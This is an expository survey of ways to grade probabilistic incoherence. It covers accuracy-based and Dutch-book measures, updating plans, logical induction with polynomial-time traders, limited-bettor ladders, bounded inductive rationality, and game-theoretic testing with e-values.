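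The accuracy measure can also rank people differently from guaranteed loss, depending on how stakes are limited. With the Brier score, the accuracy measure is the square of the guaranteed loss under a limit on the sum of squared stakes, so those two measures always give the same ranking. The ranking can differ if each stake is limited separately. Suppose one person gives probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain in each of ten cities, while another gives 0.9 and 0.7 for one city and is coherent about the other nine. Under separate limits, the guaranteed losses are 1.0 and 0.6, so the first person ranks as more incoherent. The accuracy measure is 0.05 for the first person and 0.18 for the second, which reverses the ranking because squaring gives large errors more weight.

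### Comparing two different forecasters

Most comparisons are between people whose beliefs do not lie on the same path, so the theorem about the straight path does not apply. Suppose Ann assigns 0.3 to rain and 0.9 to no rain, while Ben assigns 0.8 and 0.25. By the Brier measure, Ann's incoherence is 0.02 and Ben's is 0.00125. But if the day is dry, Ann's penalty is 0.10 and Ben's is about 1.20, so lower incoherence does not guarantee better accuracy.

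In a 2024 essay in *Synthese*, Molinari showed that De Bona and Staffel's measure equals the largest improvement in accuracy that a different forecast would have guaranteed. Some alternative to Ann's forecast is more accurate by at least 0.02 in every world, and no alternative guarantees a larger improvement. For Ben, whose number is lower, the largest guaranteed improvement is 0.00125.

The projection argument gives half of the proof by showing that the nearest coherent forecast g is sure to save at least D(g, f). The other half uses the expected saving from replacing f with a rival, calculated with the probabilities in g. Because the scoring rule is proper, no rival has a higher expected saving than g, whose expected saving is D(g, f). A rival's guaranteed saving cannot exceed its expected saving, so no rival is sure to save more than D(g, f). This half does not need the scoring rule to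 be convex.

Whether Ben is more rational than Ann depends on a further principle, that it is better to miss out on a small guaranteed improvement than on a large one. Molinari motivates it with an example in which one person picks an option that was certain to pay at least 90 less than an alternative, and a second person misses out on a certain gain of 1. The first seems the worse decision-maker, even though they may end up with more by luck. Molinari finds this intuition suggestive but inconclusive, and shows that anyone who rejects the principle must also reject some of the measure's rankings.

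The principle seems reasonable as a way of grading waste, since Ann could have gained 0.02 in accuracy whatever the weather. It is less convincing as a way of grading beliefs overall, because the waste may be a tiny part of the error. On the dry day, removing all of Ben's incoherence would reduce his penalty of about 1.20 by only 0.00125.

### Accuracy and good decisions

Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) combines the two benefits into a general account of why less incoherence is better. Staffel argues that greater accuracy makes beliefs represent the world better, and that a smaller guaranteed loss makes them a better guide to action. Konek accepts the first claim but rejects the second. In Konek's example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of heads but assigns a probability of 0.2 to both heads and tails, and one way of making his beliefs coherent leads him to make worse choices.

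The example also shows that a guaranteed gain in accuracy may be a poor choice. Joshua's present penalty is 0.68 however the coin lands. If he moves halfway towards the nearest coherent answers, to 0.35 and 0.35, the penalty falls to 0.545 for certain. If he instead moves halfway towards the known chances, to 0.2 and 0.5, it is 0.89 after heads and 0.29 after tails, which averages 0.41 when weighted by the known chances. Both moves halve his guaranteed loss. The second is clearly better for someone who knows the chances, though only the first dominates his present beliefs. Joyce had already warned, in discussing this case, that one set of beliefs dominating another is no reason to adopt it. Staffel can give the same reply, since she offers her theory as a way of evaluating people and holds that how they should repair their beliefs depends on their evidence and circumstances.

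An umbrella shows why Konek's preferred measure, a proper scoring rule, reflects the quality of decisions. Suppose that getting wet costs 1 − q and carrying the umbrella on a dry day costs q, so it is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is above q. On a wet day, a person who gave rain a probability of x makes the wrong choice whenever q is above x. Averaged over all values of q from 0 to 1, the loss is

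∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) dq = (1 − x)²/2.

On a dry day the average loss is x²/2. The Brier score is therefore twice the average loss from acting on x, if every value of q is equally likely. If decisions with q near 0 or 1 are more common or more important, the average gives other scoring rules, including the logarithmic score. Konek draws here on Mark Schervish's theorem that every continuous proper scoring rule corresponds to some weighting of the values of q.

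A person may then need one scoring rule for accuracy and another for decisions, and the two can conflict. Konek considers someone who gives 0.9 to a claim and 0.2 to its negation. If both numbers fall slightly, the logarithmic penalty is sure to fall only if the first drops by between 0.5 and about 1.13 times as much as the second. For the spherical score, another proper rule, the range is about 1.18 to 2.65. These ranges do not overlap, so no small change is sure to improve both scores. The Brier score's range, about 0.89 to 2, overlaps with both of the others. Konek assumes that a person's two rules are similar enough to avoid the conflict, but concedes that this assumption still needs a defence. The proof covers only a single claim and its negation.

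Konek is right that guaranteed loss is a poor measure of practical value. Someone who gives Joshua's coin 0.2 for heads and 0.794 for tails is open to a small Dutch book but will choose better, on average, than someone who coherently gives 0.5 to each. However, a scoring rule improves on guaranteed loss here only because it uses the outcome or the chances, which nobody can determine from the answers. Joshua could avoid 0.18 of his 0.68 penalty by logic alone, and the other 0.50 would remain at (0.5, 0.5). Knowing the coin's chances would reduce that 0.50 to 0.32 on average, but an examiner who sees only Joshua's two answers can detect only the 0.18.

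### Learning from evidence

The results so far grade beliefs at a single moment. Babic (2021) argues in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that these grades become misleading once people learn. Babic holds that if one person is less incoherent than another and both respond diligently to the same evidence, their ranking should not depend on what that evidence happened to be.

In Babic's example, two people have opinions about θ, the chance that a coin lands tails. Each spreads belief over the values from 0 to 1 in a curve, and for a coherent person the area under the curve is 1. The first person's curve is 1/(1 − θ), which has infinite area. The second's is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which has area π and the same shape as a prior that statisticians often use when they have little information. The second person is therefore much closer to coherence. They toss the coin once, and each multiplies their curve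 by the probability of the result. After tails, the first area is still infinite and the second is π/2, so the second person is still closer to coherence. After heads, the first curve is flat with an area of exactly 1, while the second again has area π/2, so the toss alone has made the first person perfectly coherent and reversed the order.

The example depends on leaving out a step of the textbook rule, which also divides the new curve by its area to make the area 1 again. Babic omits the division because it would erase the incoherence that the graded approach is meant to measure. But without it, even a coherent person seems to become incoherent, since someone who starts with a flat curve of area 1 and sees tails ends up with an area of 1/2. Babic replies that people who care only about whether someone is coherent can divide without losing anything, whereas those who think coherence comes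 in degrees face a dilemma. If they divide, everyone whose curve has a finite area comes out equally coherent, and if they don't, the ranking depends on luck. Babic raises this objection against the accuracy-based defence of approximate coherence, but finds the Dutch book defence compelling.

De Bona and Staffel take the opposite approach and look for a different way of updating. They grade a person's plan for responding to evidence, before any evidence arrives. As in the barometer example, a bad plan can cost money even if the person's present beliefs are coherent. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.4 to wind with rain, 0.4 to wind without rain, 0.8 to wind and 0.2 to no wind, and plans to give rain a probability of 0.4 on learning that it is windy. An opponent sells the forecaster two contracts: one for 0.40 that pays 1 if there is wind with rain, and one for 0.08 that pays 0.40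 if there is no wind. If there is no wind, the forecaster has paid 0.48 and gets back 0.40. If it is windy, the opponent buys a rain contract from the forecaster for 0.40, which cancels the first contract. The forecaster loses 0.08 either way, and could have avoided the loss by planning to give rain a probability of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 on learning that it is windy.

For an incoherent forecaster, the question is how much a plan adds to the loss that is already there. De Bona and Staffel limit each stake to 1, so the existing loss is the sum of the gaps between the forecaster's answers and the nearest coherent ones. A plan to give A a probability of q after learning B adds one more gap to the sum,

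|c(A and B) − q·c(B)|,

where c is the coherent assignment, now chosen to make the whole sum as small as possible. Their rule, tolerant conditionalization, picks out the plans that leave the total where it was.

Suppose Jane and Clara both assign probability 0.4 to wind with rain, 0.4 to wind without rain, 0.9 to wind and 0.1 to no wind. Their guaranteed loss is 0.1. If they learn that it is windy, Jane plans to assign 0.5 to rain and Clara plans to assign 0.3. Jane's plan leaves the loss at 0.1, as would any planned probability between 4/9 and 5/9, but Clara's raises it to 0.23. Clara cannot defend her plan by saying that 0.3 was already her probability for rain given wind. If it was, that conditional probability had already raised her loss to 0.23, and planning to act on it raises the loss again, to 0.36.

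The forecaster always has a harmless plan available, which is to find a nearest coherent assignment and update that in the standard way. For someone who is already coherent, the rule reduces to ordinary updating. De Bona and Staffel do not consider the rule a requirement, because a person who discovers the source of an error should correct it, even if doing so breaks the rule.

The rule also has a version based on accuracy, in which a scoring rule determines the nearest coherent assignment. Some coherent set of starting beliefs, combined with the same plans, is then certain to be more accurate than the forecaster's own beliefs and plans. The two versions can lead to different plans, because the sum of the gaps does not correspond to any proper scoring rule. When the starting probabilities cover a list of exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen, some plan always satisfies both versions.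 For example, Jane gives probabilities of 0.4 to wind with rain, 0.4 to wind without rain and 0.1 to no wind. If we consider only these answers, the nearest coherent ones under the Brier score are about 0.433, 0.433 and 0.133, which again give rain a probability of 0.5 once it is windy.

This partly answers Babic. A plan's grade does not depend on how the coin lands, so luck cannot reverse it. But everyone who follows a harmless plan is coherent afterwards, so differences in their degree of incoherence disappear with the first piece of evidence, much as Babic said they would if people rescaled their curves. De Bona and Staffel also deal with finite lists of statements, for which a nearest coherent assignment always exists, but none exists for Babic's first person, whose curve has infinite area.

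### The cost of finding a better forecast

When a forecast is accuracy-dominated, a more accurate one exists, but finding it takes effort that a person could spend in other ways. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, written for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that accuracy and coherence often conflict for this reason. Past a certain point, changes to a person's reasoning that raise its expected accuracy often also raise its expected incoherence.

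Suppose a forecaster has time either to study the radar or to check that the answers add up to 1. A forecaster who studies the radar answers 0.9 for rain and 0.2 for no rain, while one who checks the sum answers 0.5 for each. If the chance of rain is really 0.85, the average penalties are 0.26 and 0.50, so the incoherent answers are much better. Checking the sum after studying the radar, and correcting the answers to 0.85 and 0.15, would reduce the average penalty by only another 0.005. Thorstad's claim is consistent with the dominance theorem, which concerns finished forecasts and ignores the effort of producing them, but it weakens the case for treating coherence as the first thing a limited reasoner should improve.

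Mathematical questions cause more serious trouble. Dethier (2021), in *Accuracy, probabilism, and the insufficiency of the alethic*, points out that the dominance argument works only if every world under consideration obeys classical logic, and argues that a concern for truth alone cannot justify this restriction. Under the restriction, a person who gives 0.5 to the claim that a particular very large number is prime would lower their inaccuracy by 0.25 in every allowed world by switching to the correct answer, 0 or 1, but they cannot tell which is correct without doing the calculation.

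## Exploitation by bettors with limited computing power

De Finetti's bettor can win money from anyone who has overlooked a logical fact. One remedy is to weaken the bettor. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed less demanding versions of the Dutch book test in 1967, and Ellery Eells called for the same in 1990. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), both hoped that a reasoner who is approximately unexploitable would also reason approximately well.

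Hacking and others suggested that people's probabilities need not respect a logical connection until someone has proved it. On this view, people can be uncertain about the 87,653rd digit of π if they have not calculated it, but the view does not specify what probabilities they should assign in the meantime. A probability of 0.99 that the digit is a 7 would be as acceptable as 0.1.

Limiting bettors to fast programs does not stop them from winning money from someone on a single question. If the question is what a certain digit is, one of the ten programs "bet on 0", "bet on 1" and so on up to "bet on 9" must be right, and all ten are fast. The limit matters only when there are infinitely many questions, because no program can then have all the answers written into it in advance.

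### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) turned the idea into a precise criterion using an endless series of trading days. Each day the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence works like a contract on rain. The reasoner must buy or sell any number of shares at the posted price.

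Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. A world is plausible on day n if it makes every published theorem true and obeys the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". It may still contain a mathematical falsehood that the published theorems don't yet rule out. As the theorems accumulate, fewer worlds remain plausible.

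A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy each day, stating how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at whatever prices the reasoner posts. Its running time on day n must stay below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 10n³ steps, which is the usual definition of an efficient program. A trader can profit without judging which sentences are true. In one of the paper's examples, a trader compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation. If the prices are 0.40 and 0.45, it buys 0.05 shares of the cheaper one and sells 0.05 shares of the more expensive one, gaining 0.0025 whether or not the sentence is true.

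The strategy must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price changes the order only slightly. Suppose a sentence means "the price of this sentence today is below 0.5". Buyers profit if the price is below 0.5, because the sentence is then true, and sellers profit if the price is 0.5 or more, because it is then false. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5 could therefore profit at any price. A continuous trader that buys at 0.49 and sells at 0.51 must order nothing at some price in between, and the reasoner can post that price.

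### What counts as exploitation

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the theorem appears on day 10. After nine days the trader has spent 4.5, and its net worth is −4.5 in the plausible worlds where its shares are worthless. From day 10 onwards, no such world is plausible. After n days the trader holds n shares worth 1 each and has paid n/2 for them, so it is ahead by n/2 in every plausible world. Its possible loss never exceeds 4.5, while its gain grows without limit.

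The general definition collects every value that the trader's net worth takes, on any day n and in any world that is plausible on that day:

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }.

Here Tᵢ is the trade on day i, including the cash paid or received, and W(…) is the value of the accumulated trades in world W. The trader exploits the reasoner if this set is bounded below but not above.

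A trader exploits the reasoner only if it meets both conditions. A trader that buys one share of "1 + 1 = 2" and then stops does not exploit the reasoner, because it can win only 0.5. A trader that pays 0.5 every day for a sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute also fails, because although its possible winnings grow without limit, so do its possible losses.

A trader can exploit the reasoner even by betting on claims that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B separately. A trader buys ten shares of A at 0.2 and ten of B at 0.3, paying 5 in total. Once "A or B" has been proved, the shares are worth at least 10 in every plausible world, so the trader is at least 5 ahead. If the reasoner keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase.

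A logical inductor is a reasoner with computable prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

### Why an unexploitable reasoner exists

There are infinitely many traders, so it is not obvious that any reasoner could pass this test. Garrabrant and colleagues start with a single trader. Suppose it orders 0.6 − p shares of a sentence when the price is p, so it buys below 0.6 and sells above. If the reasoner posts a price of 0.6, the trader orders nothing and wins nothing.

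A trader that deals in many sentences may let its order for one depend on the prices of the others. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that some prices still leave it no way to profit. Under the theorem, any continuous way of moving the points of a solid cube around inside the cube leaves at least one point where it was. A list of prices can be treated as a point in a cube, which moves when each price rises by the number of shares the trader would buy or falls by the number it would sell, stopping at 1 or 0. At a point that stays where it was, the trader orders nothing, buys at a price of 1 or sells at a price of 0 for each sentence, and none of these can make money. A computer can find prices so close to such a point that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n, so its total winnings stay below 1.

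The next step combines all the polynomial-time traders into one. It numbers them 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each trader k and each whole-number budget b, it runs a version of the trader that cuts its orders whenever they could bring its total losses above b in a plausible world. The combined trader's orders are the sum of all these versions' orders, each multiplied by 2^−(k+b). Trader k joins on day k, which keeps each day's calculation finite.

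The combined trader can never lose more than 2 in total. If any single trader exploited the reasoner, its part of the combined winnings would grow without limit while the rest lost at most 2, so the combined trader would exploit the reasoner too. The reasoner sets each day's prices to keep the combined trader's winnings below 1, which means no trader on the list can exploit those prices.

### What the criterion guarantees

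Garrabrant and colleagues derive the properties of a logical inductor by describing traders that would exploit any reasoner without them. For example, the price of every sentence must eventually settle. If a price kept swinging from below 0.4 to above 0.6 and back, a trader who never held more than one share could buy below 0.4, sell above 0.6 and gain at least 0.2 each time.

The settled prices are also coherent. If a theorem's price settled at 0.9, a trader could wait for the proof to appear and then gain about 0.1 a day. Similar traders ensure that refuted sentences end up at 0 and that the prices of mutually exclusive claims add up correctly. A logical inductor also has to notice patterns before the proofs arrive. Getting theorems right eventually is easier, since a reasoner could do that by giving every sentence 0 until a proof appeared.

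Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. For each input n, the claim that the output is 0, 1 or 2 is easy to write down, but proving it may require running the program for years. If the price of claim n on day n were below 0.9 infinitely often, a trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the proof, gain at least 0.1 and start again, never risking more than 1. The day-n price of claim n must therefore approach 1, however late the proofs come. The sum of the prices for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" must also approach 1, even while nobody can tell which is true. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who trusted Srinivasa Ramanujan's later unproved results after checking enough of the earlier ones.

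The digits of π show what happens when there is no useful pattern. The nth digit is too easy an example, because a trader can calculate it by day n. The paper instead uses digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that traders can't calculate them in time. If no efficient method can pick out a group of these digits in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten, the day-n price of "the nth of these digits is a 7" must approach 0.1. The proposal to relax the rules until a proof arrives lacked this advice. A reasoner who kept saying 0.99 would lose steadily to a trader who kept selling, even though the trader knows no more about the digits than the reasoner.

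Logical inductors are calibrated in a limited sense. Suppose a logical inductor prices infinitely many claims in a sequence at about 0.8, and each claim is eventually proved or refuted. If the proportion that are true converges, it converges to about 0.8. Otherwise, it returns to about 0.8 infinitely often but may be far from it in between. In the paper's example, the sequence has one claim, then ten equivalent claims, then a hundred, then a thousand. The claims in each group are all true if that group's chosen remote digit of π is even, and all false otherwise. A price of 0.5 is right for every claim. But if the group of a thousand turns out to be true, at least 90% of the claims priced at 0.5 so far are true, and the reasoner looks badly calibrated. If an efficient program can work out how each claim turned out before the reasoner prices the next one, the average error shrinks to zero,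 so this cannot happen.

### Why the criterion is not yet a degree

The criterion only separates reasoners who pass from those who fail. A reasoner who forever prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.999 fails, because a trader can gain 0.001 a day without limit. A reasoner who forever prices it at 0.5 also fails, and the criterion does not rank one above the other.

The logical induction criterion also places no restriction on a reasoner's prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a reasoner meets the criterion. In their example, a logical inductor remains one even if it gives every sentence a price of 0 on day 23. The same would be true if its prices were absurd for the first billion days, because a trader can win only a finite amount in that time. Since real reasoners answer only finitely many questions, no record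 of their answers could show that they fail to meet the criterion.

A natural fix would be to set deadlines, for instance by requiring the price of every theorem to stay above 0.99 after some day that one can calculate from the theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no logical inductor for arithmetic can meet computable deadlines for every theorem and every margin of error. If one could, a program could decide whether any given sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time. It would find a proof if the sentence was a theorem, and otherwise it would find a missed deadline, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem settles below 1. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, as has been known since the 1930s.

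The approach can still give degrees of exploitability, for example by varying the class of traders. The construction doesn't depend on polynomial time, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit gives "dumber" inductors that run faster. A reasoner who is safe from all polynomial-time traders ranks above one who is safe only from traders whose running time is proportional to n. This method ranks two reasoners only when the class of traders one is safe from contains the other's. If one reasoner is safe from slow traders who can see past prices and another is safe from fast traders who can't, neither ranks higher.

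Exploitability can also be measured by how much a trader can win, and by when. After 1,000 days, someone who buys one share of "1 + 1 = 2" a day has won 500 from the reasoner who charges 0.5, but only 1 from the reasoner who charges 0.999. The existence proof implies an upper bound on winnings that holds every day. The combined trader wins less than 1, and all the other versions together lose at most 2, so the version of trader k with budget b wins less than 3 × 2^(k+b). For the tenth trader on the list with a budget of 5, the bound is 98,304. A bound that high is of little practical use, and it depends on the arbitrary order of the list, but it shows that a logical inductor can limit its losses to each trader at all times, which the criterion alone does not require.

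### A ladder of small groups

In a 2026 preprint, Dragonevskiy limits the number of claims a bettor can combine, rather than the bettor's computing time. A bettor at level k may use any Dutch book that involves at most k claims linked by a rule of inference, with a total stake of at most 1. At level 2, the bettor can compare a claim with its negation or with a paraphrase. At level 3, the bettor can also compare, for example, a conjunction with its two parts.

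The earlier theorem about distances still applies within a single group of claims, so the bettor's guaranteed profit is the smallest amount the reasoner's answers would have to move to become coherent within that group. The best level-k bettor chooses the group where this amount is largest. A reasoner is therefore safe at level k exactly when their answers are coherent within every permitted group of at most k claims. The best bettor's profit never falls as k increases, and it equals the full guaranteed loss once the bettor may use the whole list. Dragonevskiy calls this result the ladder theorem, credits the underlying geometry to earlier work, and claims only the link between levels and limited bettors as new.

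To see how a reasoner can pass at one level and fail at the next, suppose that Dora, Emil and Fay will each vote yes or no on a motion. A forecaster gives a probability of 0.9 to each of these claims:

- Dora and Emil will vote differently.
- Emil and Fay will vote differently.
- Dora and Fay will vote differently.

The forecaster also gives 0.1 to the negation of each claim, so no bettor can guarantee a profit by betting on a claim and its negation. Any two of the three claims can be both true, both false, or either one true and the other false, so every pair of probabilities for them is coherent. The guaranteed loss at level 2 is therefore zero.

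With three voters and two possible votes, at least two people must vote the same way, so at most two of the claims can be true. A level-3 bettor sells a third of a contract on each claim, receives 0.9 in total and pays out at most 2/3, for a guaranteed profit of about 0.233. The nearest coherent answers are 2/3 for each claim, which is also about 0.233 away from the original answer of 0.9.

No fixed level catches every error of this kind. Suppose five people sit in a circle, each votes yes or no, and the forecaster gives 0.9 to each claim that two neighbours will vote differently. Any four of the five claims can be true or false in any combination, so the answers pass at level 4. But the five claims cannot all be true, because the vote must change an even number of times around the circle to end where it started. A level-5 bettor who sells a fifth of a contract on each claim therefore receives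 0.9 and pays out at most 0.8.

The lower levels are useful because they take little computation to check. A list of 100 claims contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and each triple has at most eight combinations of truth values. For any fixed k, the work grows only polynomially with the length of the list, whereas Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that checking the whole list for coherence is NP-complete.

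The saving depends on already knowing which combinations each small group allows. In the colouring problem of Georgakopoulos and colleagues, the hard part is finding out whether the network has any legal colouring. An auditor who relies on local rules can check that each small piece has one, but even if they all do, the whole network may have none.

Dragonevskiy also shows that partial repairs improve accuracy. The answers that pass at level k form a convex set containing every possible world, so the right-angle argument from the accuracy results still applies, and moving to the nearest point in the set lowers the Brier penalty in every world. Suppose the forecaster had given 0.9 to each of the three voting claims and 0.3 to each negation. The nearest answers that pass at level 2 are 0.8 and 0.2. Moving to them lowers the total penalty by 0.06 however the three people vote, even though a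 level-3 bettor can still win about 0.133.

Unlike logical induction, the ladder gives a number for any finite list of answers, and Dragonevskiy has used it to measure and train language models. However, its bettors do not learn from experience. They would never profit from someone who assigns probability 0.99 to each remote digit of π being a 7, as long as that person also assigns 0.01 to it not being a 7 and assigns consistent probabilities to the other possible digits.

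### From beliefs to decisions

A reasoner may need to choose between options instead of posting prices for every sentence. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) adapts the approach to an agent who faces a sequence of decisions. For each one, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent never learns what reward the other options would have given. The theory leaves those rewards undefined, so they can't be used to calculate a measure such as swap regret, the cost of not having consistently replaced one action with another.

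In place of traders, there are hypotheses. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option each time and promises a reward for taking it. The agent must satisfy two conditions:

- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed the rewards received, on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good reason to keep rejecting it. The agent must test it by following its recommendations on infinitely many occasions, and the running total of reward minus promise on those tests must fall towards minus infinity.

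An example shows how the conditions work together. In round t, the agent can take a sure payment or an option that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Suppose the sure payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, and the agent can't predict the digits better than chance. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. It always keeps this promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least the sure payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The digit pays 0.5 on average, which is more than the hypothesis promises, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument works for every promise below 0.5, so in the limit the estimate must be at least 0.5.

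In the long run, the agent must estimate at least 0.5 when the sure payment is 0.3 and at least 0.6 when it is 0.6, so its estimates must average at least 0.55. Because the estimates must not exceed the rewards on average, the agent must also earn at least 0.55 on average. Always taking the sure payment earns an average of 0.45, and always taking the digit earns 0.5. To earn 0.55, the agent must take the digit when the sure payment is 0.3 and the sure payment when it is 0.6, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

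The theory also handles a decision problem that a logically omniscient agent cannot solve. The first option gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this decision, and 0 otherwise. An agent who knew every logical fact would know which option its program was going to choose. Whichever it was, the other would look better, so the agent's choice would contradict what it knew. An agent who follows the two conditions occasionally tests the second option, receives 0 every time, and learns to choose the first.

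Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option always guarantees at least a certain reward, the agent's average reward eventually reaches that level. Turning down a bet is such an option, so the agent cannot keep losing to Dutch books forever. They also show that agents with limited computing power can meet the conditions. But the conditions again apply to an infinite sequence, so an agent could make terrible choices for years and still satisfy them.

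### Objections to limiting the bettor

The most serious objection to using these theories to grade a real reasoner is that they give no guidance at any finite time. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this. They write that a theory could not tell people in practice what odds to give on a particular unproved conjecture, and that their agent has to learn to bet 50-50 on remote binary digits of π but need not start that way. Garrabrant and colleagues likewise describe their algorithm as impractical, with "abysmal" running time. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out exactly, but whose idea of combining many predictors and giving more weight to those that are simple and successful is now common in statistics and machine learning.

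The comparison is a fair defence of logical induction as an ideal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, still presents logical induction as an answer to how confident to be before a proof is available. In Levine's example, a program can read another program's code and must decide whether to cooperate with it. The program may have to act before it can prove what the other will do, so it needs a degree of confidence. But any finite record satisfies this ideal, so we cannot use it to tell which of two forecasters did better last month.

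The choice of traders is also partly arbitrary. Garrabrant and colleagues chose traders that run in polynomial time because this class is mathematically convenient. With this choice, the pace of the questions hardly matters. A logical inductor that learns a pattern at one claim a day will also learn it at two claims a day, or when it must judge claim n² by day n. But the definition also counts a trader that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps on day n as efficient, although no computer could run it for long.

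The ladder's levels depend on how the questions divide up the subject. A forecaster who gives 0.9 to each of the three voting claims is committed to at least 0.7 for the single claim that all three are true. That claim is a contradiction, so if the forecaster answers 0.7, a bettor can sell them that one contract and keep the 0.7. Exposing the error now takes one claim instead of three, and the forecaster loses three times as much per unit of stake.

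In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that a logical inductor relies on one chosen formal theory to determine which claims are true, with no account of why anyone should trust that theory. They also object that it leaves out the relationship between a claim about one number and a claim about all numbers or some number. The second objection goes too far. If the axioms include ordinary logic, "7 has this property" implies "some number has this property", and the settled prices must be consistent with that. However, a logical inductor can become certain of every individual case without becoming certain of the general rule. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method could guarantee certainty of the general rule in such cases and also be coherent in the limit.

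Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose settling such bets through a game. The holder of a contract on "some number has this property" may exchange it for a contract on any finite list of candidates. For a contract on "every number has this property", the opponent chooses the list. After enough exchanges, only a claim that a computer can check remains. No formal theory is needed to decide who gets paid, but prices lose their usual link to beliefs, because traders don't always have an incentive to bid up to their own probability that the sentence is true.

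## Calibration and regret as tests against outcomes

A coherent forecaster can be badly wrong about the world. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 football matches a 70% chance of a home win and a 30% chance of any other result, and the home side wins 50 of them. The two probabilities add up to 1 for every match, so no Dutch book exists. Yet a bettor who suspected that the forecaster overrated home sides could have profited by selling home-win contracts at 0.7 all season.

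Unlike de Finetti's bettor, this one takes a risk. If the home sides had won 70 matches, selling at 0.7 would have made no profit. The bettor's success depends on the results as well as the forecasts, so it tests the forecaster's knowledge.

### The Sceptic's capital

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2018), in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe such a test as a game between Forecaster, Sceptic and Reality. Sceptic starts with a capital of 1, and each round has three moves:

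1. Forecaster announces a probability p for an event.
2. Sceptic chooses a number of contracts s, positive for buying and negative for selling.
3. Reality reveals y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and Sceptic's capital changes by s(y − p).

Sceptic may never place a bet that could take its capital below zero. Everyone sees all the moves, so Forecaster can learn from earlier rounds. The larger Sceptic's capital grows, the worse Forecaster has done.

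In the football example, suppose Sceptic thinks that home sides win half the time. To make capital grow as fast as possible in the long run, Sceptic should size each bet so that the outcome multiplies the capital by Sceptic's probability for it divided by Forecaster's. This is known as Kelly betting. Here it means selling about 0.95 contracts for each unit of capital, which multiplies the capital by 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, after a home win and by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, after any other result. After 50 of each, in any order, the capital is

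(0.5/0.7)⁵⁰ × (0.5/0.3)⁵⁰ ≈ 6,100.

The natural logarithm of the capital has grown by about 0.087 per match. If the home sides had won 70 matches, the same bets would have reduced the capital to about 0.0003.

This growth rate is itself a graded measure. If a forecaster always says p and the event happens with frequency f, the best rate that Sceptic can achieve is

f·ln(f/p) + (1 − f)·ln((1 − f)/(1 − p)),

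which is zero only when p = f. It is also the average amount by which the forecaster's logarithmic penalty exceeds that of someone who said f every time, so for this scoring rule the betting measure and the accuracy measure coincide. Small errors are hard to exploit. Sceptic needs about 34 matches to multiply the capital by 20 when the true frequency is 0.5, but about 520 when it is 0.65.

Sceptic does not have to know the frequency in advance. Sceptic can start from 0.5 and, after k home wins in n matches, bet as if the chance of a home win in the next match were (k + 1)/(n + 2). This method ends the season with a capital of about 760, which is an eighth of what Sceptic would have had by knowing the frequency from the start but is still strong evidence against the forecaster.

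*Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (Shafer, 2023) uses the same calculation to grade constant forecasts. A forecast's grade depends on the factor by which a bettor would have multiplied their capital by betting against it using the most successful rival constant forecast. With cutoffs adapted from the statistician R. A. Fisher, a forecast is good if this factor is at most 2, fair up to 5, poor up to 15 and unacceptable beyond that. For an event that happened 70 times in 100, forecasts between about 0.64 and 0.76 are good, and those below 0.59 or above 0.80 are unacceptable. Shafer offers these grades only as a description of the data, because the most successful rival is known only in hindsight.

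### Why Sceptic can stop at any time

If Forecaster's probabilities are right, every bet is fair, so Sceptic's expected capital stays at 1 whatever the strategy. Suppose Sceptic plans to stop on reaching some amount C. The expected capital is still at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching C is at most 1/C. This is Ville's inequality. If the forecaster's probabilities had been right, Sceptic's capital would have had at most a 1 in 6,100 chance of ever growing that large. Statisticians use the term e-value for any nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true, and Sceptic's capital is an example. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, recommend e-values for data that researchers check repeatedly, because someone who runs an ordinary significance test after every new result and stops at the first significant one will find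 significance far too often. In the 1930s, Joseph Rhine's laboratory stopped its extra-sensory perception experiments with each subject once the success rate looked significant.

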